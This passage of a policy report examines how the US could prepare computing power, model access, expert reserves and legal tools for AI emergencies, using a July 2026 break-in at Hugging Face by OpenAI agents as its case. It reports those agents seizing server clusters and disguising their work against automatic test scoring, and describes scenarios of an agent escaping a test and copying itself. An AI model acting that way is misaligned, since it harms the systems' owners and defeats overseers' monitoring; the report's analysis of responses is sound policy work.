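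| Medicare event to OpenAI's discovery | up to 54 | earlier monitoring; perhaps computing power |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | at least 29 | a duty to report early |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 | a contact point staffed day and night |

More people or computers might have reduced the delays in only the first and fifth rows, and the evidence for those is thin. Most of the time was spent noticing, deciding and telling others. The 26 days in the third and fourth rows delayed only the understanding of the attack, since the break-in was over. A reserve of experts with signed agreements could still have saved much of that time, which matters if similar agents are running elsewhere.

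### How soon everyone has the ability

The July attack came from a company that could switch its models off, but nobody can do that once the files of an equally capable model are on thousands of private computers. Defenders can therefore plan around the time lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. That is roughly how long they have to repair vulnerable software, choose their own tools and train people before many more attackers have the same ability.

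In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). If the prototype that led the July attack had been on the market, those estimates would imply an open-weight equivalent between mid-October 2026 and mid-March 2027.

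Three months is a short time by the standards of the older reserves. The 2026 oil release needed nine weeks just to reach its planned rate, and the US government typically takes months to hire AI security specialists. If officials spend a month deciding whether a new ability is dangerous, they have two months left for the rest of the response.

The leading models also keep improving during the gap. METR measures progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model usually completes. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at about 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for tasks that they complete half the time. For hacking tasks, the institute had estimated about eight months in 2025, and newer models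 have since run ahead of its trend. If task length doubles every *d* months, then over a gap of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

| Doubling time | Growth over a 3-month gap | Growth over an 8-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 6.3 times |
| 4.2 months | 1.6 times | 3.7 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |

When an open-weight model catches up with the leading model's predecessor, a defender using the leading model would still have a modest advantage. If the gap is three months and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.2 months, the defender's model could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the open-weight model could. That advantage disappears if the defender has to wait for permission to use the model.

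Both figures are unreliable as forecasts. Epoch's three months is an average across general tests, so the gap could be wider for long hacking campaigns, which demand persistence as well as skill. An attack like July's also takes a lot of computing power, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Open-weight developers might stop publishing their best models. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure models whose task length exceeds 16 hours, so the latest doubling times are partly extrapolated.

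Other uncertainties would shorten the time defenders have. If somebody stole a leading model's files, the gap would be zero. The estimates also start from a model's release, but the July attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training its "highly persistent" model on 11 June, 30 days before the break-in began. A government that learns of an ability only when a product is released could lose much of its warning time, and in this case it would have had no warning.

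The next incident may also be harder to notice. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The July agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that investigators could read afterwards, and they aimed their disguises at the test's automatic scoring. Agents that tried to hide from people, and were better at it, could take longer to detect just as AI capabilities are advancing faster.

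## Reserving computing power and model access for an AI emergency

The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack used credits from OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because commercial models refused to help. A government that doesn't want to depend on such arrangements needs its own claim on computers and models. The US government helped arrange one for supercomputers in March 2020, when scientists needed them for COVID-19 research.

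### The computing consortium of 2020

On 11 March 2020 IBM began exploring how the owners of large computers could help with COVID-19 research. Several were already helping on their own. The National Science Foundation had offered time on its machines on 5 March, and Google was offering $20 million in cloud credits through a Harvard institute. IBM wanted one place where any researcher could apply to use any of the machines. It took the idea to the White House on 17 March, and the President announced the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium on 22 March. The first proposal arrived two days later, and the first project started on 26 March, 15 days after IBM began. The dates come from *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), a history by the organisers.

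The organisers saved most of their time by skipping contracts. Each member agreed to a short statement of intent to provide machines and staff for free, at its own risk and without liability to the others. The organisers also used an application system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year for the NSF. One committee judged the science and another matched the approved projects to machines. Each researcher then signed up with the owner of a machine, which typically took a day or two, although the organisers had expected this step to be slow.

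The consortium started with about 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and had more than 600 within several months, including about 50,000 graphics processors. Its website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists the machines. Two of them, one at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and one in Japan, supplied nearly half the total. By 15 May, 54 days after the announcement, 50 projects were running, according to the NSF. The final count was 114 projects.

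Researchers used the machines to study the structure and spread of the virus, search for drugs, and simulate air flow and demand for hospital beds. Most of the work was basic science or early drug development at universities. Because its members had signed no intellectual property agreement, the consortium took only projects whose results could be published openly, which made it less useful to companies working on treatments. Its organisers also brought in the health agencies late. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) concluded that earlier work with those agencies could have made the consortium more useful for patient care. A list of projects is weak evidence of the consortium's benefit, because most of these researchers might eventually have found computing time elsewhere.

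The consortium had no standing cost, but other scientists' projects had to wait while the machines were used for virus research, and the staff took on the extra work. One centre, at Berkeley Lab in California, gave 2.5 million node-hours to COVID-19 research (a node is one of the many linked computers in a supercomputer), 1.4 million of them to consortium projects. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, an association of researchers, objected that the effort was ad hoc and took a lot of work to set up, when any delay can be critical. The paper recommended having experts on call, and described good data as an even more basic need than computing power.

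Fifteen days would be fast enough for an emergency that unfolds over the three months or so before an open-weight model catches up. It would have been too slow in July 2026, when the agents controlled several of Hugging Face's server clusters within 13 hours. Members may also be less willing to share their machines than they were in 2020, when the machines were used for open research, with no secrets at stake and nobody to blame. In an AI emergency, the owners of the machines may be the company in trouble or its competitors.

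### The blueprint, and what became of it

In October 2021, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across the US government, proposed making the arrangement permanent. It modeled the proposal on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the merchant marine, the civilian ships and sailors that the military can call on in wartime. Government laboratories, universities and cloud companies would sign agreements in advance. A small office would recruit them, write criteria for activation and hold at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve each activation.

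The council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and the software to link the machines another $2 million. It also wanted agencies to buy 20 percent more computing capacity than they needed. A laboratory would use the extra machines for its normal work and, in return, give up a much larger share of its whole system in an emergency. For an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing, the extra capacity would cost $100 million, 25 times as much as the office and the software together.

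This is a sensible trade, since the extra machines do useful work every day, but it depends on the laboratories honouring it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, was one of only seven organisations and individuals to answer the council's request for comments. It argued that members should not be allowed to refuse when their machines match the need. Airlines, by comparison, can refuse a mission only because of operational risk.

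The first exercise took place almost three years later, on 21 August 2024, when 20 experts from agencies and universities discussed two imagined disasters, a leak of liquid natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and a volcanic eruption in the Pacific Northwest. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) records the results. According to IDA's summary, *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025), the participants found that the reserve could do many things but that nobody had decided which of them it should do. They also found that agencies lacked the legal authority to cooperate and should get it before a crisis. The participants did not have to move any computing jobs between machines, so the exercise did not test how quickly this could be done.

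The reserve now consists of a "Pilot Program Office". In February 2026 NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, listed five member organisations for the office but no machines under agreement and no activity after a workshop in March 2025. It also gave the Strategic National Stockpile as the model instead of the air fleet, which may mean that the reserve's scope is still undecided.

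### The proposals of 2026

Interest in reserving computing power revived because the military's use of AI rose steeply with the war in Iran. In May the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called computing power "a bottleneck" and said use of the Pentagon's networks had quadrupled, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. The Pentagon had just signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI products on its classified networks.

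On 26 May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the leaders of Congress for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, power and technicians that the government controls and keeps up to date. He argued that models improve within months while new computing capacity takes much longer, so the government has to build it before the need arises. His example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it was already in place. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this proposal, since it could sell its models for use on any secure government machine that can run them.

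Lehane's comparison with the oil reserve fits the purpose of a computing reserve but not how it would work. Oil left unused this year can be used next year, but an idle hour of computing is lost. Like a fleet of aircraft, a computing reserve therefore can't accumulate, and it can't run dry either. The same chips are available again as soon as the emergency ends, which mostly removes the oil reserve's problem of slow refilling.

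In August, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026) chose the air fleet as its model. The think tank was founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who invests in AI companies. It wants the Pentagon to negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance and certify them in peacetime so that they can switch to classified work in a war. It reports that the military's use of one targeting system during the first 38 days of the Iran war peaked at 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, about 45 times the earlier level. Stanley's much lower figure, 894 million a day, covers only the work of AI agents. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request already includes nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure, and the think tank expects that a war with China would need far more capacity than the Pentagon has planned.

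Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major on a fellowship at Georgetown University, argues against a stockpile. She writes in The Hill that a store of chips would sit idle between crises, compete with commercial buyers and perhaps still be too small. *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (Carroll, 2026) instead proposes letting the military run classified work on commercial chips in an emergency, with software controlling who can see the data and wiping it afterwards. She puts private investment in AI hardware at about $320 billion in 2025. She has no product to sell, though the Space Force is building a reserve of this kind for satellites.

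In *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (CNAS, 2026), Joshua Marcuse also argues that the Pentagon should move from government-only data centres to commercial ones. He discloses in the essay that he is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, and Google would be among the companies selling that capacity.

The Army is meanwhile trying a hybrid. According to *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026), it offers private developers land on its bases in exchange for access to computing power, and in March it conditionally selected investment firms for sites in Texas and Utah. By November it was seeking proposals for nine bases and would consider only proposals that included a power plant, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026).

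Almost all of these plans are for wars. Lehane mentions cyber defence, but none of the proposers describes a reserve for investigating or containing a dangerous AI system. If the contract lets only the Pentagon activate a reserve, the people responding to an AI incident would have to ask the Pentagon for machines, possibly during a war, when the military wants all of them.

### A recent copy of the air fleet

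The Space Force's Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve is the closest thing to a trial of the air fleet model in a technical service. It is needed because US companies own about eleven times as many satellites as the US government, as Nguyen notes. When hackers disabled a satellite internet service on the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, SpaceX sent thousands of terminals to replace it.

The Space Force introduced the idea of a commercial reserve fleet in 2022. In March 2025 it signed its first contracts, with four companies that track objects in orbit. The 90-day contracts were worth $1.1 million in total, about $275,000 a company, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force's Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*. Members receive intelligence about threats and take part in war games. For 2026 the Space Force asked for $7.5 million to pay up to ten companies,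 and it aimed to award those contracts by the end of the year. Nguyen cites a report from late 2024 that the service planned 20 contracts by 2026.

It took about three years to get from the idea to contracts, which were tiny relative to the budget, and the hard terms were still unsettled. The Space Force had not decided who pays if an enemy damages a member's satellite, the same question that confused the airlines in 1990. It was also considering a "denial of service" order, a form of pre-emption right that would make a company stop selling to certain customers or regions. Some companies objected that such an order could break their existing contracts. The Space Force thinks it may need Congress and other agencies to resolve these matters.

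A cloud company would probably raise the same objection. Its customers include hospitals and banks, and some of them will have bought guaranteed capacity so that nobody can take it away.

### What 10,000 accelerators would cost

Accelerators are chips built for the calculations that AI models need, and most are Nvidia graphics processors. Suppose a government wants 10,000 current ones within 48 hours of an order. That is far more than the uses so far would have needed. Assuming one accelerator handles 500 tokens a second, the wartime peak of 20 billion tokens a day would occupy about 460. The outside researchers at OpenAI used roughly $67,000 of credits a day, which would rent about 930 accelerators at $3 an hour. A reserve of 10,000 makes more sense for retraining a large model, which Carroll says often takes thousands of chips, or for checking many organisations' software at once.

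Large buyers rarely publish what they pay, so the prices here are round estimates for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An accelerator costs $60,000, including its share of servers and cables, and rents for $3 an hour. It stays useful for five years, and the government pays 4 percent interest.

Buying 10,000 accelerators costs $600 million, or $135 million a year over five years with interest. Data centre space adds perhaps $30 million a year, staff and repairs $15 million, and electricity for the idle machines about $5 million, for a total of $185 million a year. If the government used the machines for one month a year, each hour of use would cost about $26 per accelerator, almost nine times the rental price.

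The government could instead rent the same machines out, on condition that tenants leave when it needs them. Tenants would want a discount for that risk. If they pay $2 an hour and use the machines 80 percent of the time, the rent comes to $140 million a year. Electricity rises to $12 million, so the cost before rent is $192 million and the net cost is $52 million. At the full price of $3, the machines would more than pay for themselves. Nearly all of the standing cost is therefore the discount. (Rents usually fall as newer chips arrive. If the average over five years were $1.50, the net cost would be $87 million.)

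Under a retainer, a cloud provider owns the machines, sells them to its customers and promises to clear 10,000 on request. It would want at least its expected loss:

retainer ≥ chance of a call in a year × accelerator-hours taken × loss per hour

A 30-day call takes 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If a call comes once in ten years and each of those hours costs the provider $10 in refunds and lost customers, the retainer has to be at least $7 million a year. A provider without flexible customers might have to give every affected customer the same $1 discount as in the previous case, which would cost $70 million. During a call, the government would also pay about $22 million in rent for the month.

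| Arrangement | Standing cost per year | Same, if chips last three years | What has to happen within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned and idle | $185 million | $266 million | staff start the machines and load the software |
| Owned and rented out | $52 million | $133 million | tenants save their work and leave |
| Retainer | $7 million to $70 million | the provider bears the risk | the provider moves its customers |

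The range for the retainer is wide because there are few prices to compare a quote with. MeriTalk reported in July 2025 that the commodity-like market for computing power that the Trump administration wanted did not exist, though one may have begun to form since. The government could also compensate companies with business, as the Air Force does with its fixed buy, by letting only those that pledge machines compete for its ordinary cloud contracts. The standing cost would then be hidden in slightly higher contract prices.

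Owning idle machines is worth the extra money only if the retainer might fail and the failure would be very expensive:

extra yearly cost < chance of an emergency in a year × chance that the provider fails × harm from the failure

Keeping machines idle costs $115 million a year more than the most expensive retainer. If an emergency comes once in ten years and the provider fails to deliver one time in five, each failure would have to cause almost $6 billion of damage to justify the extra cost. Few incidents so far have caused nearly that much, but an attack on a power grid or a payment system could.

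All three arrangements also need the users to be ready. In 2020, signing up a researcher took a day or two even when everyone hurried, which would use up most of the 48 hours. The government would have to name the users, create their accounts and load the tools in advance.

### Giving defenders the model early

Access to a model can be arranged before an emergency, much as FEMA positions water before a hurricane. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, part of a wider effort called Daybreak, gives organisations with verified duties in cyber defence the company's most advanced models for hacking and defence. Lehane says the aim is to equip defenders before criminals and hostile states can exploit the same advances.

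Such a programme is useful because it saves weeks at the start. Suppose an open-weight model with the same ability appears 90 days after the leading one, vetting a defender takes 30 days, and the defender then needs 75 days to find and repair the flaws in its systems. (The 30 and 75 days are invented.) If the company starts vetting on the day of release, the repairs finish on day 105, 15 days after the open-weight model appears. A defender vetted beforehand finishes on day 75, and one that also gets the model a month before release finishes on day 45. The Pentagon received Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same day as the public in May 2026, which Marcuse calls unprecedented. That was quick for the government, but it gave the Pentagon no head start because everyone else had the model too.

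Prior approval might also have helped Hugging Face in July, since an already verified company could have asked for looser safety filters. It is unclear whether OpenAI's programme would have covered a company like Hugging Face.

Early access to a model raises two problems familiar from disaster relief. The first is predicting who will need it. Giving a model to the maker of a widely used program is like stocking a central warehouse, because one repair protects every customer who installs it. Giving it to each water utility is like keeping supplies in every town. This protects local systems that the software maker never sees, but only if the utility employs someone who can use the model. Most small utilities probably don't, so their access would go unused, like relief supplies stuck at the port in Puerto Rico.

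The second problem is that reserved model access goes out of date. At the recent pace of progress, a defender with an eight-month-old model might manage tasks only about a quarter as long as those a defender with the newest model could. Approval for access should therefore carry over automatically to each new model, much as FEMA should have reordered water as it left the warehouse.

Unlike water, a model that is good at finding flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands. If each approved organisation has a chance *q* per year of misusing its access or losing it to a thief, the chance of at least one such case among *n* organisations is

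1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance (*q*) of having its account stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with 100 organisations and 63 percent with 1,000. A provider can limit the damage by cutting off a stolen account, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the model. But it has to notice the theft first, and OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agents were doing. This is a good reason to start with the few hundred organisations whose repairs protect the most people, and to add others as monitoring improves.

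### Where the reserve would be weakest

Chips become outdated much faster than ships or shells. If the best accelerator doubles in speed every two years, a reserve that replaces a fifth of its chips each year has slightly less than half the computing power of the same number of new chips. Old chips can still run many models, so the loss matters most for retraining and for the newest models, which may need more memory than old chips have. A retainer passes this problem to the provider, but the contract then has to specify computing power and memory, because a provider that owes only a number of chips has an incentive to pledge its oldest ones.

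The next weakness is that everyone may want chips at the same time. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) expected AI chip production to be the main limit on new computing capacity for at least a year. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. An emergency in Taiwan would threaten the supply of new chips for the reserve and everyone else when the military would want them most.

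Carroll's worry that a stockpile would drive up prices is less convincing for a reserve of this size. The $600 million purchase is about 0.2 percent of the $320 billion that she says was spent on AI hardware in 2025. The worry is justified for the much larger stock that a war with China might require.

A dangerous hacking model would raise demand more directly, because banks and hospitals would all want to scan their systems in the same week, using the machines that the government had reserved. A pre-emption right gives the government priority, but the government may then be taking computers from some defenders to give to others. It should rank the uses beforehand, so that a hospital scanning its own network doesn't lose its machines to a less urgent government job.

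Converting a commercial data centre to secure work is probably the step most likely to break the 48-hour promise. Current rules allow classified work only in dedicated, government-controlled facilities. Commercial centres may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. Google already uses software controls to protect sensitive but unclassified government data. Carroll expects such controls to improve, though she concedes they are not foolproof. These controls are a particularly uncertain defence in an AI emergency, because the system responders are studying may be good at getting past them.

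GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models, is a recent example of how fast the department can set up an AI service when its leaders push. It opened 54 days after the order to launch it, which Marcuse calls an astonishing sprint. The Special Competitive Studies Project is right to propose certifying the buildings in peacetime. Building on Army land would solve part of the problem by putting the machines behind a military fence, but the technicians would still need clearances.

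Finally, the provider may be the source of the emergency. In July, a government that had reserved machines or models at OpenAI would have been relying on a company that was still working out what its own agents controlled. The provider could also refuse to help. Fortune (2026) reported that after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's terms of use, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, voiced concern about what would happen in the next war if "some refusal happened". He was worried about a model refusing to help the military, but a company that doesn't want an investigation could also refuse to help an investigator.

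Retainers with two providers would reduce the risk. If each fails one time in five and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 25. Two full retainers would cost at most $140 million a year, still less than the idle machines would cost. But the failures would not be entirely independent, because several AI developers rent from the same few cloud companies and nearly all use Nvidia's chips. The two contracts should at least be with companies that don't host each other's models.

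A small stock of the government's own machines would cover the first days. At the prices above, 1,000 idle accelerators would cost about $18.5 million a year and could support an investigation as large as the one at OpenAI. They should hold a vetted open-weight model, because no company could switch it off or change its filters to make it refuse requests. With a retainer for the other 9,000, the whole reserve would cost between about $25 million and $82 million a year. Its weak point would be the open-weight model, which would trail the best closed models by several months and might be far less capable than the system under investigation.

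## Reserving experts and legal authority for an AI emergency

Reserved computers are little use without experts who can work out what a dangerous AI system is doing and have the legal right to examine it. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could do so only because the company invited them. A government that wanted to send its own team would have had to find and hire experts, clear them to see secret material, and persuade the company to let them in.

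### Seven imagined emergencies

For *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked AI security practitioners which crises could plausibly happen within two to five years. It kept seven in which outside experts would add a lot to what the government can already do and the federal government would have a clear reason to act.

| Crisis | What the experts would do |
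|---|---|
| A company's model works out secrets about American spy satellites from public sources | establish how much has leaked and check other models |
| A military warning system raises false alarms and skips the required human checks | find the cause and stop the system acting alone |
| A foreign state has hidden a trigger in the AI that protects the power grid | find the trigger and design a manual override |
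| An intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test and copies itself | track the copies and help cloud companies cut them off |
| Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish it | judge the danger and tighten security elsewhere |
| An attacker gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen | trace the model and block the method |
| A drug company's agent designs a poison and tries to get it into a reservoir | shut the agent down and look for other plots |

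The study's seven scenarios are illustrations, and it gives them no probabilities. But one of them, in which an intelligence agency's AI agents escape from a test, partly happened eight months after the study came out, with OpenAI's agents instead.

The power grid case shows why experts might have to work on a system that is still running. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in power flow, while the AI reports no problems. Leaving the AI on may help the attacker, but switching it off would remove the operators' automatic threat detection just after a hostile state has invaded an American ally.

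Three of the seven cases (the satellite leak, the warning system and the escaped agent) involve secret systems or information, so people without a security clearance could not help much with them.

### Why hiring takes months

The government has few such experts. In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its leading group for testing AI models, had just over 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but some have since left. Nobody in government keeps a complete list of AI security specialists who hold clearances.

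Most of the others work for companies, universities, nonprofit groups or government-funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE. IAPS compared three ways to bring them in for short periods.

| Route | Who can come | Time to hire | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | usually 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | negotiable; the lender can pay everything |
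| Expert or consultant appointment | anyone | possibly fast, but internal reviews can slow it | the government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | depends on the category, often anyone | weeks or months | the government |

An agency could use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow experts from universities and from research groups like METR and Redwood Research, which studied the July attack, but not from companies such as Anthropic, where much of the expertise is. It could sign agreements in advance and call people only when it needs them. But the lender can end the arrangement at any time, and an emergency that makes the government want an expert also gives the lender a reason to keep them. The Air Force had the same problem in 1990, when it wanted freighters that airlines were about to use for Christmas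 parcels.

Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, but those people are not allowed to do the work of regular employees. That is a problem when the government already has people who test models and needs more of them. Schedule A appointments have fewer limits on the work, though some categories allow only 30 to 60 days of service a year. Their main drawback is pay, because the appointee's outside employer cannot share the cost and the best-paid researchers at leading companies earn more than $1 million a year.

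Clearances can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances that much of this work requires, and most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Rules on past drug use deter or exclude other candidates.

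These times are too long for either deadline an AI response faces. The July attack spread within hours. Open-weight models take longer to catch up with leading models, but if the government approached an expert on the day a leading model gained a dangerous ability, that expert might still be waiting for a clearance when an open-weight model gained it too.

### A corps, and a reserve by memorandum

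IAPS recommends a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of experts whom the government would vet and clear before any emergency. Members would train together regularly and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists. They would serve as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government only part of the year, with looser conflict-of-interest rules. Its study compares four places the government could house the corps: the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

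It also makes five smaller recommendations, including faster clearances, a new hiring route for company staff and an inventory of the experts the government already employs. It considers the corps the only measure that might be enough by itself.

President Trump ordered something similar in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Office of Personnel Management, the government's hiring agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The order sets no size, budget, training or call-up time, and the deadline is easy to meet because it only requires starting efforts. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the reserve as a proposal in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

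ARI, an AI policy group, notes in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* that the reserve has no money from Congress and no law behind it, so it might not survive a change of president. The memorandum itself cancelled an earlier president's order on the same subject, National Security Memorandum-25. ARI wants Congress to write a reserve of experts with clearances into the annual defence bill. In June the House's drafts of that bill contained trial recruiting programmes and training requirements that mention AI, but no measure specifically for AI experts.

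### What a corps of 200 would cost

Suppose the corps has 200 members, 25 for each of the eight specialisms that IAPS lists. The pay limit for expert appointments was about $163,000 a year in 2025, or $627 for each of 260 working days. Each member trains for 15 days a year and receives a retainer of a tenth of the yearly limit.

The retainer and the other prices are assumptions. A clearance costs $10,000 and lasts five years, and travel costs $300 a day. A permanent office employs ten people at the same pay limit, and benefits add 35 percent to their pay.

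| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retainers | 200 × $16,300 | $3.26 million |
| Pay for training days | 200 × 15 × $627 | $1.88 million |
| Travel | 200 × 15 × $300 | $0.90 million |
| Clearances | 200 × $10,000 / 5 | $0.40 million |
| Permanent office | 10 × $163,000 × 1.35 | $2.20 million |
| Total | | $8.64 million |

That is about $43,000 a member, roughly a fifth of the cost of employing the same 200 people full time at the government's pay limit. The total is about a third of the cost of the cheapest version of the 10,000-accelerator reserve. If an emergency happened once every five years, the corps would have to prevent about $43 million of damage each time to break even.

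The estimate is most sensitive to pay. A researcher who earns $1 million a year makes about $3,800 a day, and matching that for training days would raise the total to about $18 million, which the appointment rules would not allow. More likely, employers would keep paying their people during training, as some companies do for military reservists, but the corps would then depend on the goodwill of companies it may have to investigate.

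### When the employer is the problem

Many AI researchers hold shares or stock options in their employers. A reserve member with such a stake could profit from information learned in government service, or steer a decision in the company's favour. Members also expect to return to their jobs afterwards, which gives even those without shares a reason to go easy on their employers.

The ordinary federal conflict rules apply to all three hiring routes. Special government employees face looser rules, and contractors are only partly covered. Using those two categories would let more people serve legally, but it would do little to make their findings credible, because few people would trust a report on OpenAI written by its own employees.

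The affected company's employees would still be needed because they know the system best. They could take part on the company's behalf, with a duty to answer questions and run the system on request, while people from elsewhere decide what happened and what to do. Staff from rival companies also have the right skills, but they could learn a competitor's secrets or gain from a harsh finding. They might instead develop ways to detect similar agents elsewhere without seeing the affected company's code.

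The conflict-of-interest rule determines how many corps members the government can call on in an emergency. Suppose 120 of the 200 members work for four leading laboratories, 30 at each. Excluding only the affected company's staff leaves 170 members. If two companies are in trouble, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in the summer of 2026, 140 are left. If the government excludes everyone from all four laboratories, 80 are left.

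Some of the rest will be unavailable for other reasons. If a fifth of the members leave each year and clearing a replacement takes nine months, 30 of the 200 places are always waiting for a clearance. Suppose also that only 60 percent of the remaining members can come at short notice. With one company excluded, the number who can serve is

200 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.6 ≈ 87

With all four excluded, the corps could send about 41 people, or five for each specialism. It would then cost about $210,000 a year for each person it could send, five times the cost per person on the list.

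The government should also avoid counting people whose companies would need them at the same time. The Air Force already excludes military reservists when it counts an airline's crews. For the same reason, the government should not count a laboratory's own incident team.

### Legal tools to prepare in advance

According to IDA, participants in the 2024 tabletop exercise on computing power concluded that agencies should settle their authority to cooperate before a crisis. Much of the preparation for an AI emergency could build on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government get what it needs from private industry.

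One part of the Act authorizes priority orders, which FEMA used for hurricane supplies in 2017. WTOP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the same authority to keep electricity and gas flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis. It can therefore cover continuing services as well as goods, and would probably cover computing time.

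Another part lets the president control how companies distribute goods and services when priority orders are not enough. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is based on this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). The same power could support a pre-emption right over commercial data centres, though a contract signed in advance, like those with the airlines, would leave less to dispute in an emergency.

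The Act is much weaker as a way to change an AI model. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic open its technology to unrestricted military use, and defence officials threatened to invoke the Act if it refused. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The Act is also not an obvious way to make a company switch something off, since its purpose is to get things made and delivered.

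The Act also allows voluntary agreements, in which companies cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Trump approved their use for munitions in June 2026 after nine months of preparation, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, hoped the companies would work together on "nasty issues" in their supply chains.

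AI developers, cloud companies and security firms could sign a similar agreement to compare evidence of attacks. If preparing it took nine months, an agreement begun on the day of the Hugging Face break-in would have been ready in April 2027. Competition law does not seem to be why OpenAI and Hugging Face lost four days in July, so the agreement would have helped mainly by naming the people to call.

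Agencies can also secure experts through contracts. IAPS suggests adding crisis clauses to agencies' existing contracts with research organisations and keeping some experts on "zero-hour" retainers. An agency can also sign a general contract with several firms and then order specific work from them quickly. Such a contract takes a long time to set up, so the agency has to do it before the emergency.

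To avoid the delays and gaps seen in the July investigation, a standard data-sharing agreement could state which records a company must keep out of its agents' reach and how soon it must hand them over. It could also let investigators search the records themselves and limit what the company may remove from their report.

Trump's June memorandum is a starting point. In it, he told security agencies to partner with willing AI companies to share information about threats and help vet their staff. He also ordered the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind, but it could delay a company's response when it finds its model misbehaving on a military network. The contracts should name someone who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

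### What the government can compel now

Most of the recent federal measures on AI safety depend on companies' consent. In the White House accord of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These commitments are not legally binding.

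An executive order of 2 June created a review of new models before release, which is also voluntary. Companies may submit a model 30 days before release, whereas an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Because the review is tied to releases, it would have given no warning of the July attack. The administration reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

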